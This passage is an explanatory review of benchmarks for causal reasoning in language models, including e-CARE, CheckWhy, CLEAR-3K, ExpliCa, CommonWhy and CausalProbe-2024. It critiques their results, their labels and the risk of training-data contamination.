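Newer models answered "yes" much more often. Gao and colleagues call this causal hallucination, the tendency to assume a causal link whether or not there is one. The overall scores show that the models also got better at telling the two kinds of pair apart, at least up to GPT-3.5. A model that answers "yes" too readily may still have useful knowledge about causes, but its "yes" answers are unreliable.

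Some of the apparent hallucinations on e-CARE come from the data. A wrong option only has to be less plausible than the right one, so it can still be causal. In one printed example, a mother abandons her child, and the leader of an orphanage decides to find a kind person to adopt the child, but the dataset labels this pair as non-causal. In another, a teacher wants students to think spontaneously, and "various elimination processes" are adopted "to achieve that". A model that answered "yes" was marked wrong. Both pairs may be side effects of the adversarial filtering, which puts options next to events they weren't written for.

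This problem doesn't affect the other main test, in which models read real sentences and judged whether two events in them were causally related. Annotators had labeled the pairs in three collections of text. GPT-4 identified 92% to 97% of the causal pairs but only 34% to 41% of the non-causal ones. In one sentence, a man who had been fired walked into his old office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. Asked whether "fleeing" and "walked" were causally linked, a model reasoned that people flee from intimidating situations and answered "yes", though the annotators had labeled the pair non-causal. Small models trained on each collection did better overall than GPT-4.

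Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons for the tendency. The first is that people write down what causes what but seldom mention that two things are unrelated, so models are trained on few examples of unrelated things. This is plausible, though they don't test it.

The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. Gao and colleagues applied it to a small model, FLAN-T5-Large, using a public dataset from Anthropic. On one of the three collections, the model's accuracy on non-causal pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. The preferred answers in that dataset contain "yes" about twice as often as "no", which could explain the drop.

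But their results for OpenAI's models don't fit this account very well. They describe text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with RLHF added. On the same collection, the newer model identified 68% of the non-causal pairs, compared with 43% for the older one, and it also improved on the other two collections. On e-CARE, however, it became more likely to answer "yes". RLHF may therefore push a model in either direction, depending on the task and the answers it rewards.

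Showing a model worked examples tended to make it worse at recognising non-causal pairs. When text-davinci-003 was given one causal and two non-causal examples from e-CARE, the share of causal pairs it identified rose from 41% to 90%, but the share of non-causal pairs it identified fell from 86% to 41%. Its overall accuracy barely changed. Asking for step-by-step reasoning with examples had a similar effect. Gao and colleagues also examined 100 mistakes from each of three models in the sentence task. The most common mistake was inventing a condition that would make the causal link work, which accounted for 31% of text-davinci-003's mistakes and 45% of GPT-4's.

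Inventing a missing condition is also a large part of writing an explanation. It can produce a good rationale for a causal pair or a convincing account of a causal link that doesn't exist. The explanation task uses only causal pairs, so a model that treated every pair as causal would lose no points. A model can therefore be good at explaining causal links and bad at judging whether they exist, as Gao and colleagues found, without having two separate abilities.

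Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2 explain both the right and the wrong option for 500 e-CARE questions. The models wrote each explanation as a series of "if–then" steps. GPT-3.5 then translated the steps into a logic program, and software checked whether the conclusion followed from them. It followed about equally often for right and wrong options.

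The explanations did differ in other ways. Those for wrong options used more steps, introduced more new concepts and contained more words such as "probably" and "might". A simple formula that combined these features with logical consistency and the strength of each step picked the explanation of the right option 70% to 74% of the time. When asked to choose the more plausible of the two explanations, GPT-3.5 was right only 43% to 61% of the time, while people were right 90% to 92% of the time. The people were the paper's authors, so their score may be a little high, but that would not explain so large a gap.

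## Can models tell whether a proposed explanation is right?

A tester has to include bad explanations to catch a model that treats every proposed causal link as real. The most useful bad explanations share a topic, and often much of their wording, with good ones.

To test whether models can recognize a correct explanation, CheckWhy supplies arguments for and against the same causal claim. CLEAR-3K pairs one true statement with another that may have nothing to do with why the first is true. ExpliCa tests whether a model can distinguish an event that caused another from one that only came before it.

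### Arguing for and against a claim

Si and colleagues built CheckWhy in 2024 from the WikiWhy pairs that had passed their filter. GPT-4 first merged each cause and effect into a single claim. For example, one claim was that military crises made the denarius, a Roman coin, less pure in silver. GPT-4 then wrote evidence for each claim, starting from the WikiWhy rationale and adding facts until the effect seemed to follow. The evidence it wrote for the denarius claim was that military crises disrupted trade and raised government spending, which led to a financial crisis. The state responded by issuing more coins, as Roman law allowed, and the coins became less pure.

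To write evidence against a claim, GPT-4 invented the opposite effect and explained how the same cause could lead to it. A made-up example for the denarius would be that soldiers refused bad coins during a crisis, so the mint made purer ones. GPT-4 was instructed to find creative opposites instead of just adding negative words.

Some items have too little evidence to decide either way. Si and colleagues made these by deleting statements at random from a complete argument, or by mixing statements from the arguments for and against. They also added 8 to 12 distractors, statements from elsewhere in the dataset with similar wording and meaning. In a typical item with a complete argument, about 4 of the 14 statements belong to that argument.

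Thirteen trained students then edited the items or decided which to keep, with an agreement of 0.75 (Fleiss's kappa). An item about South Jordan, a city in Utah, shows why editing was necessary. The claim is that an ancient lake left the area flat, and GPT-4's evidence included a statement that the lake bed "is the primary reason" for the flatness, which just repeats the claim. The edited argument leaves out that statement and adds a step about how the lake's sediment spread.

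The finished dataset has 19,596 items in 6,532 sets of three. Each set has one item whose evidence supports the claim, one whose evidence refutes it, and one whose evidence isn't enough to decide. A model therefore can't find the answer from the claim alone. The arguments average 3.14 steps, about twice the length of WikiWhy's rationales.

However, the labels depend on the evidence supplied, not on what happened. Even if military crises really did lead to the debasement of the denarius, the right answer is "refutes" when the evidence points that way. Si and colleagues acknowledge this, and they told models in the prompt not to worry about whether the evidence was correct. CheckWhy therefore tests whether a model can follow an argument to its conclusion, and a historian who ignored the evidence and answered from knowledge would do badly.

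There are four tasks, which differ in how much of the argument the model receives:

- **Starting statements only:** the model sees the claim, the statements that the argument starts from and the distractors, and chooses a label.
- **Full argument:** the model also sees the later statements and the links between them.
- **All statements, no links:** the model has to supply the links as well as the label.
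- **Starting statements, argument missing:** the model has to write the rest of the argument and choose a label.

These are the accuracies for the two tasks that only require a label. The columns with two labels leave out the items with too little evidence:

| Model | Starting statements, three labels | Starting statements, two labels | Full argument, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on CheckWhy | 73.3% | 76.9% | 88.0% |
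| Transformer-XH, trained on CheckWhy | 63.2% | 78.9% | 90.4% |
| CodeT5+, trained on CheckWhy | 72.8% | 65.6% | 79.3% |
| ChatGPT | 37.8% | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4 | 49.6% | 62.5% | 72.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The GPT-4 version dates from November 2023. There seem to be no published CheckWhy scores for newer models, so the table shows how models did at that time.

### Did the links help?

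Every model in the table did better with the full argument than with the starting statements alone. Si and colleagues conclude that seeing how the evidence connects is important for checking a causal claim. But the full argument also adds new statements, which could account for the improvement.

The task that provides all the statements but no links helps separate the effect of the later statements from that of the links. GPT-4 got 72.5% of the labels right without the links and 72.8% with them. CodeT5+ got 86.6% without the links and 79.3% with them, though in the task without links it also had to learn to supply them, which may have helped. The later statements therefore seem to have mattered more than the links.

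This is a problem because the last statements in a refuting argument nearly state the opposite effect. In the made-up denarius example, a model could answer "refutes" as soon as it read that the coins became purer. It could do this by noticing the contradiction, without judging whether a military crisis would make the coins purer.

GPT-4's 72.8% accuracy was probably also uneven across the two labels. Its F1 score on the same task was 71.0%. If this is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, as seems likely, GPT-4 was right on about 98% of the items with one label and 48% of those with the other. Perhaps it answered "supports" too often. The links lead from the evidence to the claim in both kinds of item, so even a refuting argument looks like a supporting one.

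### Why did BERT beat GPT-4?

BERT is a far smaller and older model than GPT-4, but it was about 14 points more accurate on the starting statements with two labels. This is partly because BERT was trained on thousands of labeled items, while GPT-4 saw only a few examples in its prompt and had to work out what "supports" and "refutes" meant in this unusual setting.

BERT may also have learned to recognize traces that GPT-4 left in the evidence it wrote. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found such traces in another kind of dataset, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The study hid the first sentence, which should have made the task impossible. A version of BERT trained on human-written items still labeled 88% of GPT-4's items correctly, compared with 72% of the human-written ones. Even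 a simple program that looked only at single words labeled 82% of GPT-4's items correctly.

Human-made fact-checking data has similar problems. Guo, Di and colleagues (2025), in *MuPlon*, note that words such as "not" and "nothing" often appear with the label "refute", and that models come to rely on them.

Two features of CheckWhy make this harder. GPT-4 was told to avoid simple negation, and most of the statements in an item are distractors from other arguments. The distractors would mix telltale words from both kinds of argument, so BERT would first have to use the claim to find the relevant statements. But finding them may have been easier for BERT than for GPT-4, because Si and colleagues drew the distractors from the whole dataset, and BERT could have seen some of them in training as evidence for other claims.

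Models may also be able to recognize the items with too little evidence by their length. The published averages imply that these items have about 6 statements each, compared with about 14 for the others. This doesn't match how Si and colleagues describe adding distractors, so the averages may count something different. BERT doesn't seem to have made full use of any such difference in length. If it had recognized all of these items and done equally well on the rest, its score with three labels would have been about 85% instead of 73%.

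The arguments that models produced give another reason to doubt that BERT's lead reflects better reasoning. When models received all the statements and had to link them, human raters judged 62.2% of GPT-4's arguments and 62.5% of CodeT5+'s to be logically coherent, even though CodeT5+ scored 14 points higher at choosing the label. There is therefore no sign that CodeT5+, the trained model, followed the arguments better, but the raters saw only about 40 arguments from each model, so the true rates could differ by about 20 points.

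However, longer arguments were harder for trained models. When CodeT5 had to write the rest of the argument, its accuracy on the labels fell from 80% for one-step arguments to 69% for three steps and 65% for five. There is no obvious reason for telltale words to be rarer in longer arguments, so the trained models probably did more than spot them.

A simple check would be to train BERT with the claim hidden. Without the claim, nobody could know what the evidence was supposed to support, so a score well above 50% with two labels would have to come from patterns in the remaining text that hint at the label. Si and colleagues don't report this check, so for now BERT's lead mainly shows that a model can learn CheckWhy's labels from examples.

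### True statements that explain nothing

CheckWhy's bad arguments lead to the wrong effect. An explanation can also be bad because it has no bearing on what it is meant to explain, even though it is true and on topic. In *CLEAR-3K*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) draw examples of this kind from the "assertion–reason" questions often included in Indian school exams. Each question has two statements, and the student decides whether both are true and, if so, whether the second explains the first.

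In one biology question, the assertion is that the cerebellum coordinates movement and posture, and the proposed reason is that the medulla oblongata controls coughing, sneezing and vomiting. Both are true statements about the brain, but the second doesn't explain the first.

Liu and colleagues collected 3,008 such questions from textbooks, exams and curriculum materials for grades 9 to 12. About 84% are on mathematics or science, and the rest are on history, geography, economics and political science:

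| Kind of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Both true, and the reason explains the assertion | 1,177 |
| Both true, but the reason doesn't explain the assertion | 718 |
| Assertion true, reason false | 616 |
| Assertion false, reason true | 497 |

As a check, two experienced teachers answered 300 of the questions and agreed with 96% of the labels. Most of the disagreements were about whether one of two related statements explained the other.

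Liu and colleagues asked models whether a reason "causally explains" an assertion, but not all the explanations are causal. One mathematics question asserts that if two angles form a straight line and one is 70°, the other is 110°. The reason given is that such angles add up to 180°. This explains why the angle is 110° but doesn't cause it to be. A strict reader might therefore answer "no", and mathematics makes up a quarter of the questions. The wording doesn't seem to have lowered scores much, since the models did better on mathematics than on most other subjects.

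### How the errors change with size

Liu and colleagues tested 21 open models from five families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). The most informative items are the ones where both statements are true, because a model can't reject an explanation just by spotting a factual error. For these, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 if all the answers are right and about 0 if they have no relation to the right ones:

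MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(P × N × P′ × N′)

TP is the number of good explanations the model accepts, and FN is the number of good ones it rejects. TN is the number of bad explanations it rejects, and FP is the number of bad ones it accepts. P and N are the total numbers of good and bad explanations, while P′ and N′ are the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. Qwen3-14B accepted 938 good explanations and rejected 237, and it accepted 169 bad ones and rejected 546. This gives an MCC of 0.55.

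The table shows some of the results for pairs where both statements are true. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters:

| Model | Good explanations accepted | Bad explanations rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 53% | 68% | 0.21 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 76% | 0.55 |
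| Qwen3-32B | 85% | 69% | 0.55 |
| Gemma3-4B | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Gemma3-27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5-nano | 74% | 80% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 66% | 0.55 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that small models are too skeptical and large ones too permissive. The Llama models fit this pattern best, but even their rejection rate changes mostly between the two smallest models. Llama3.2-1B answered "no" to nearly everything, whether or not the explanation was good, so its 87% rejection rate doesn't show careful judgment. Llama mostly improved from 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, accepting 32 points more of the good explanations and rejecting only 4 points fewer of the bad ones.

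The other families don't follow a single pattern. Qwen3's ability to reject bad explanations rose and then fell as the models grew, and Gemma3 was very permissive at both 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. There is better evidence that the strongest models still accepted a quarter to a third of the bad explanations. The result was similar in the original four-option format, where Qwen3-32B treated 27% of the bad explanations as good.

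Doubtful labels are unlikely to explain why the best scores all stop at about 0.55. Even if all the teachers' disagreements with the labels concerned pairs of true statements, the teachers would still have agreed with the labels on about 94% of such pairs, while Qwen3-14B got 79% right.

GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, both small models from 2025, are the newest models with published scores on CLEAR-3K. Liu and colleagues gave them 400 questions, 200 of which had two true statements, so the individual percentages have margins of error of about 6 to 9 points. The results don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would also score no higher than 0.55.

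The models also did better in some subjects than others. Averaged over the largest models from four families, the MCC was 0.32 for biology, 0.37 for physics, 0.53 for mathematics and 0.58 for economics. Grade level may explain part of the gap between biology and economics. The economics questions all came from grades 9 and 10, where the models generally did better, while most of the biology questions came from grades 11 and 12. Liu and colleagues suggest that biology is harder because biological events have many interacting causes, but this is also true of economic events.

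### Do models confuse similarity with causation?

To find out why models accepted bad explanations, Liu and colleagues used another model to measure how similar in meaning the two statements in each pair were. These are the average similarities for Qwen3-14B when both statements were true:

| | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reason explains the assertion | 0.593 | 0.557 |
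| Reason doesn't explain the assertion | 0.580 | 0.547 |

Qwen3-14B accepted pairs that were more semantically similar than the ones it rejected, whether or not its judgments were correct. Three other models showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that models "rely heavily on semantic similarity" and use it as a substitute for causal understanding.

The pattern is real but weak. If the similarities are roughly normally distributed, there is about a 62% chance that a bad explanation Qwen3-14B accepted is more similar to its assertion than one the model rejected. The chance would be 50% if similarity made no difference. The model's answer must therefore depend mostly on other factors.

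Similarity is also a legitimate clue to some extent. Good explanations in CLEAR-3K are slightly more similar to their assertions than bad ones are, averaging 0.586 compared with 0.555, so any model that answered well would tend to accept the more similar pairs. This can't explain the difference among the bad explanations alone, but a bad explanation about the same organ or reaction as the assertion may be both more similar to it and closer to explaining it. In that case, the model would be responding to how nearly the reason explains the assertion rather than to similarity itself.

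It is also odd that Liu and colleagues ran their significance tests on simulated data with the same averages and spreads as the real similarities. Their conclusion probably holds, because a direct calculation from the published averages also finds differences too large for chance. The results for Phi-4-14B, their main example, are more puzzling, because one table shows it accepting 78% of the good explanations while the counts in another give 89%.

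When one of the statements was false, similarity mattered less for the two larger models in the analysis. The pairs that Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted had an average similarity only 0.003 higher than the pairs it rejected. The difference was 0.024 for Qwen3-8B and 0.036 for Phi-4-4B. Larger models may be better at detecting a false statement before its similarity affects their answers.

To settle the question better than these averages can, a tester could reword a bad explanation so that it shares more words with the assertion without explaining any more, and see whether the model changes its answer. For example, "the medulla oblongata controls the coordination of coughing" is closer than the original wording to the statement that the cerebellum controls "the coordination of movement". If models then accepted many more bad explanations, similarity would be causing the errors.

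### Telling "because" from "after"

A cause usually comes before its effect, so a model could mistake any earlier event for a cause. Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, tested this with 600 pairs of short English sentences, each describing an event. They intended a third of the pairs to be causal, a third to be related only in time and a third to be on the same topic but otherwise unrelated. The model has to choose the best of four words to join the sentences:

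| | Earlier event first | Later event first |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | so | because |
| Only in time | then | after |

For example, "so" fits between "Jude walked under the rain for an hour" and "Jude got sick". If the sentences are reversed, the right word is "because". "After" fits between "The girl put her books in the backpack" and "The girl finished her homework".

Miliani and colleagues removed other clues by leaving out causal verbs such as "produce" and replacing pronouns with names or nouns. They also measured how often words from the two sentences occur together in a large collection of text, and found no significant difference between the causal, temporal and unrelated pairs. A model therefore can't succeed just by treating strongly associated words as a sign of causation. This is a clear advantage over CLEAR-3K, where similarity is a partial clue.

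Fifteen native speakers rated how acceptable each pair was with each word, in both orders, and the word with the highest average became the correct answer. In *LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian*, Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues later counted the same ratings and found that the speakers preferred a causal word for 12% of the pairs the researchers had meant to be related only in time.

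This is understandable, because the two are often hard to tell apart. The girl may well have put her books away *because* she had finished her homework. If only the top-rated word counts as correct, a model can lose a point for choosing a word that readers found almost as good.

GPT-4o scored highest of the seven models, at 78%, where guessing would give 25%. It saw four examples, then rated each version of a pair from 1 to 10, as the human readers had. The score excludes pairs that readers considered unrelated. When GPT-4o got the kind of relation wrong, it more often mistook a relation in time for a causal one than the reverse. It usually still got the order of the events right, for instance by choosing "because" instead of "after".

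### The order in which a sentence mentions events

Miliani and colleagues report that models generally did best on causal pairs when the cause came first. That is true of GPT-4o when it rated the sentences, but the pattern reversed in the other two formats. These are its accuracies by correct answer, with four examples in the prompt:

| Format | so | because | then | after | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
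| Rating each version | 83% | 74% | 80% | 75% | 78% |
| Filling in the missing word | 44% | 80% | 77% | 74% | 69% |
| Multiple choice | 47% | 77% | 68% | 33% | 59% |

GPT-4o did 9 points better with the cause first when it rated sentences, but 36 points worse when it filled in the missing word and 30 points worse in multiple choice. An error in the published prompt may have contributed to the 36-point gap, because the prompt lists "thus" as an option instead of "so", although "so" is the answer in one of its examples. The multiple-choice prompt has no such error. The order of events clearly affects GPT-4o, but these results don't show that one order is easier for it in general.

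For the five open models, Miliani and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model. They counted the word that gave the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. Average accuracy was 63%, far higher than the same models usually achieved when asked for an answer. Falcon, for example, got 66% by perplexity but only 19% when it rated the sentences without being given examples. Miliani and colleagues suggest that small models encode more information about causal relations than they can express in their answers.

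However, the perplexity results were very uneven, with average accuracy of 89% when the right word was "so" and 19%, worse than guessing, when it was "after". When "after" was right, Gemma and Falcon often had the lowest perplexity for "so", which would give sentences like "The girl put her books in the backpack, so the girl finished her homework". Part of the high score for "so" may therefore come from a general preference for that word, or for treating the first event as the cause of the second.

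Other experiments show more directly that models use the order in which events are mentioned as a clue to what caused what. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) had a language model write stories from diagrams of which events caused which. Some stories mentioned causes before effects, and others mentioned effects first, as in a fundraiser that "was made possible" by an earlier wine tasting. Models answered causal questions very well when causes came first, but less well when effects did. They relied less on order when they drew up their own diagram of causes before answering.

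*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports a similar result for some of the models it tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. The affected models were significantly less accurate when the text mentioned the effect before the cause, especially if it had no explicit causal word.

A training experiment suggests that models may learn to infer causation from the order in which a text mentions events. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on texts that related pairs of events in time. One version always mentioned event X before event Y, and the other always mentioned Y first. The model later inferred a causal link between X and Y only when the test sentence mentioned them in the same order as the training texts. It had learned the events' positions in the text instead of the relation between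 them. People often mention causes first when they tell a story, so ordinary training text could teach the same shortcut.

### Newer models on the same sentences

The most recent results for ExpliCa's sentences come from 2025, when Bondielli and colleagues translated the 600 pairs into Italian and tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. None reached 70%. The researchers report that GPT-4o scored about 20 points lower in Italian than in English, and take this as a sign that models still depend on a text's wording rather than on causal reasoning.

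GPT-4o's 20-point drop in Italian may not be due only to the language. The Italian test used only multiple choice, a format in which GPT-4o scored between 54% and 67% in English, depending on the setup. If the drop is measured from its best English score of 78%, much of it could come from the change of format. The Italian test also seems to include the pairs that readers considered unrelated, for which none of the four words is a good answer. The correct answers came from English speakers, and Italian speakers might use the translated words a little differently.

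One result suggests that these tests underestimate newer models. Most models in the Italian study had to answer immediately, in at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text). An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which can write out its reasoning first, did much better when allowed to do so and came close to the GPT models. The English study didn't include any reasoning models. The leading models now reason before answering, so they would probably score well above GPT-4o's 78%.

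Temporal relations seem to be harder for models than causal ones. The models in the Italian study did slightly better on causal pairs than on temporal ones, and *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), another test of what models infer from connecting words, found a similar pattern. In that test, 13 of 17 models scored at least 5 points above chance on both types of connective in the group that includes causal ones, but their performance on temporal connectives was largely inconsistent. When models call a relation causal that is only temporal, the error may therefore come partly from a weak understanding of time.

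*CausalityCheck* (2026), a newer test of a related skill, turns one causal reasoning dataset into several tasks to see whether models that succeed at one also succeed at the others. The 18 models it tested still misidentified causal chains, and they relied on what usually happens instead of working through the given causes when the task required them to.

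## Are models recalling explanations they have already read?

A model may have been trained on the article behind a WikiWhy question. *Gap-K%* (2026) notes that Wikipedia is in the training data of many language models. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as examples of text that models had already been trained on. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data includes test items or the text they came from.

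Toroghi and colleagues argue that a model can answer most of WikiWhy's questions by repeating or rewording a Wikipedia article. In their example, the question is why thousands of people evacuated from northeastern China, and the answer is the flooding triggered by Typhoon Bolaven. A model that remembered the Wikipedia sentence could give this answer without knowing anything about floods.

This criticism applies to the cause but not to the rationale, the part of each WikiWhy item that explains how the cause led to the effect. Toroghi and colleagues treat the typhoon as the whole explanation and don't mention the rationale. Recalling Wikipedia could therefore help a model a great deal with finding the cause in the answer-and-explain task, but much less in the explanation-only task.

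A model also doesn't remember everything it has read. GPT-3 probably found the cause for only about a fifth of the WikiWhy questions when given only the question. Newer models are likely to remember more.

### How much do newly written rationales help?

Ho and colleagues anticipate this worry, writing that the common-sense knowledge in the rationales is "unlikely to be easily memorized". Paid workers wrote the rationales for the dataset, so no earlier text contained them word for word.

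However, Ho and colleagues gave the workers a link to the full article to encourage them to use topic-specific information. Some rationales may therefore reword another part of the article, though nobody seems to have counted how many do.

Other rationales state facts that appear in many texts, such as that burning coal leads to air pollution. A model can recall this without having seen the WikiWhy item. A person explaining Turkey's lost working days would also remember a general fact and notice that it applies, so this kind of recall isn't a fault in the test. It would be a problem if the model had read an article that covered the whole chain, from coal to pollution to sickness to missed work, because it could then repeat the chain without working out any of the links.

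The dataset has also been online since 2023. Ho and colleagues keep the questions and answers in separate files, which addresses a common form of contamination. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) checked six multiple-choice benchmarks and found that when a test question had leaked, the answer had usually leaked with it.

But the separation is easy to undo. The project's website includes a short script that joins the files, and posting the joined files online would defeat the purpose of separating them. Several papers also print complete items, and CheckWhy recombines much of the material.

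Leaked items can raise scores considerably. Shi and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on general text mixed with 200 examples from each of several benchmarks. The model then got 64% of those examples right on average, compared with 53% of examples from the same benchmarks that weren't in its training text. The difference was 23 points for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but there was no gain on film reviews. When the researchers used a learning rate one tenth as high, so that each example changed the model less, the average difference was only 4 points.

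These figures don't apply to WikiWhy, because the experiment used much less text than full training does. As *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) points out, a proper test would involve retraining a model without the suspect examples and checking whether its score fell, which is expensive. No one seems to have done this for WikiWhy. Later researchers have instead written questions that a model is unlikely to have seen answered.

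### Questions that no article answers

Toroghi and colleagues built CommonWhy from general rules instead of existing sentences. It took three steps:

1. They collected common-sense rules from three older datasets and had GPT-5.1 write more like them. Two people checked each new rule independently, and only rules that both accepted went into the dataset.
2. They turned each rule into a question and answer with blanks, then searched the Wikidata database for people, places and events that fit.
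3. Two people looked through the Wikidata facts for each question and listed other causes that would also explain the effect. A cause became an accepted answer only if both had found it.

One rule is that people don't need a visa to attend an event if the host country exempts their country's citizens from short-term visas. Filling in the blanks gives the question of why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final in London. The rule's answer is that she is a German citizen. The fact-checkers added that she is also a British citizen and has diplomatic status as a senior official.

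Accepting several answers is a clear improvement on WikiWhy's single reference answer. If Barley weren't German, she still wouldn't need a visa, because she is British, so it would be wrong to insist on only one of these answers. The answer about diplomatic status is more doubtful, since not every senior official is a diplomat and watching football is not official business.

Another question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah for president of South Korea. The accepted answers are that An is not a South Korean citizen, that An was born in 2003 and Choi became president in 1979, and that there was no public vote. It is hard to imagine an article discussing this. But both examples are about something that didn't or couldn't happen, and each answer is a fact that meets the conditions of a rule. Asking how a lack of money delayed a subway line is quite different.

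To see whether models depended on familiar subjects, Toroghi and colleagues divided the questions into two equal halves by how many facts Wikidata had about the subject. Both halves used the same rules. These are the shares of answers that GPT-4o judged correct:

| Model | Well-known subjects | Rarer subjects | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
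| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

Each half has 7,500 questions, so the differences have a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The differences for o3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could therefore be due to chance, while the other three are probably real but small. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models seem to have no published scores.

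### What does the small difference mean?

The small difference between the two halves seems to be only weak evidence that the models weren't repeating explanations from their training data. If they had been, we might expect them to do much worse on rarer subjects, because people have written less about them. But few people have written down why even a famous person wouldn't need a visa for a particular match, so the models had little opportunity to repeat an explanation in either half.

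The comparison is a better test of how much the models depended on recalling facts about the subject, such as a person's citizenship. o3 failed on 32% of the questions about rarer subjects and 31% of those about well-known ones, so obscurity can't be the main reason for its failures. But the rarer subjects were only relatively rare, since every subject had to be in Wikidata along with the facts needed for the question.

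Checking facts against Wikidata didn't help much either. Toroghi and colleagues tested KGR, a method in which GPT-5.1 drafts claims and then corrects them using the database. Compared with GPT-5.1 alone, KGR scored about 2 points higher on well-known subjects and 1 point lower on rarer ones. Missing facts may not have been the problem, or KGR may have been bad at finding the right facts.

A simpler experiment could separate these possibilities. The dataset already includes the relevant Wikidata facts for each question, so a researcher could put them in the prompt. If a model still failed, it either couldn't apply the rule or gave an answer that wasn't on the list. Toroghi and colleagues don't report such a test.

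Some of the failures could be valid answers that were not on the list. A cause was listed only if both people found it, which kept bad answers out but also excluded good ones that only one of them noticed. If one person had overlooked Barley's British citizenship, a model that mentioned it could have lost the point. Both people also worked from a selection of Wikidata facts, while a model may know something that the selection leaves out. This is more likely for well-known people, so it could hide part of the difference between the two halves. But well-known people may also have more accepted answers, which would make it easier to match one.

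It is also unclear how many of the accepted explanations were fully true. Toroghi and colleagues broke the answers that GPT-4o had judged correct into separate claims and checked each one against Wikidata and, if necessary, Wikipedia. They found that these answers often contained unsupported claims, especially about rarer subjects. They call these claims hallucinations, but some may be true and missing from both sources, and such gaps are also more likely for rarer subjects.

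### News from after the models' training

A test can also rule out recall by using events that happened after a model's training data ends. For *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025) built CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and Guardian articles published between 1 January and 29 April 2024. The training data of the four models they tested ended between September 2021 and August 2023.

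They distinguish two levels of causal reasoning. At level 1, a model retrieves causal knowledge that it learned in training or finds in the prompt. At level 2, it works out causal knowledge that is new to it. They argue that current models are limited to level 1, based on how models predict the next word and how they score on this benchmark.

The benchmark has three versions, and each question comes with a short passage of background:

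- **Easy:** GPT-3.5 read an article and wrote multiple-choice questions in the style of an older dataset.
- **Hard:** GPT-3.5 summarized the article, picked out causes and effects, and invented false ones to use as wrong options.
- **Multiple-answer:** GPT-4o mini wrote questions with one to four correct options, and the researchers checked the answers by hand.

The easy and hard versions each have 3,461 questions. Chi and colleagues compared them with three earlier benchmarks, including CausalNet, a set of 1,000 scenarios that ChatGPT had written:

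| Model | COPA (2011) | e-CARE (2022) | CausalNet (2024) | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 85.7% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.8% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

All four models did worst on the new questions. Chi and colleagues conclude that this is mainly because the text is new, and that the models had been relying on memory. They also say that scores fall steadily as the benchmarks get newer, but in their table three of the four models scored 7 to 8 points higher on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE.

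### Were the new questions just harder?

The easy and hard versions come from the same articles, so they are equally fresh, yet every model scored 5 to 7 points lower on the hard version. The way GPT-3.5 wrote the questions must have caused this drop, which is nearly as large as the 6 to 10 point drop from e-CARE to the easy version.

The number of options may explain much of the rest. COPA and e-CARE questions have two options. The multiple-answer version of CausalProbe-2024 has at least four, and the other two versions probably have four as well, since Chi and colleagues describe all three as having similar formats. If Claude 3 Opus could answer 72% of the e-CARE questions and guessed on the rest, it would score 86% with two options, which is its actual score. With four options it would score 79%, not far above the 76% it scored on the easy version. The same calculation predicts 72% for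 GPT-3.5, which scored 73%, but both Llama models scored higher than predicted.

This calculation is rough, because models often rule out some options without knowing the answer. The background passages also help models answer the new questions. On the hard version, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-3.5 still score 10 and 5 points below the prediction, so the number of options can't fully explain their scores.

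Some of the answers may be wrong. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers in the hard version, but when it was tested on the questions, it gave the same answers only 67% of the time. It had the whole article when it wrote the questions but only a short passage when it answered them, so the passage may sometimes leave out information a reader needs.

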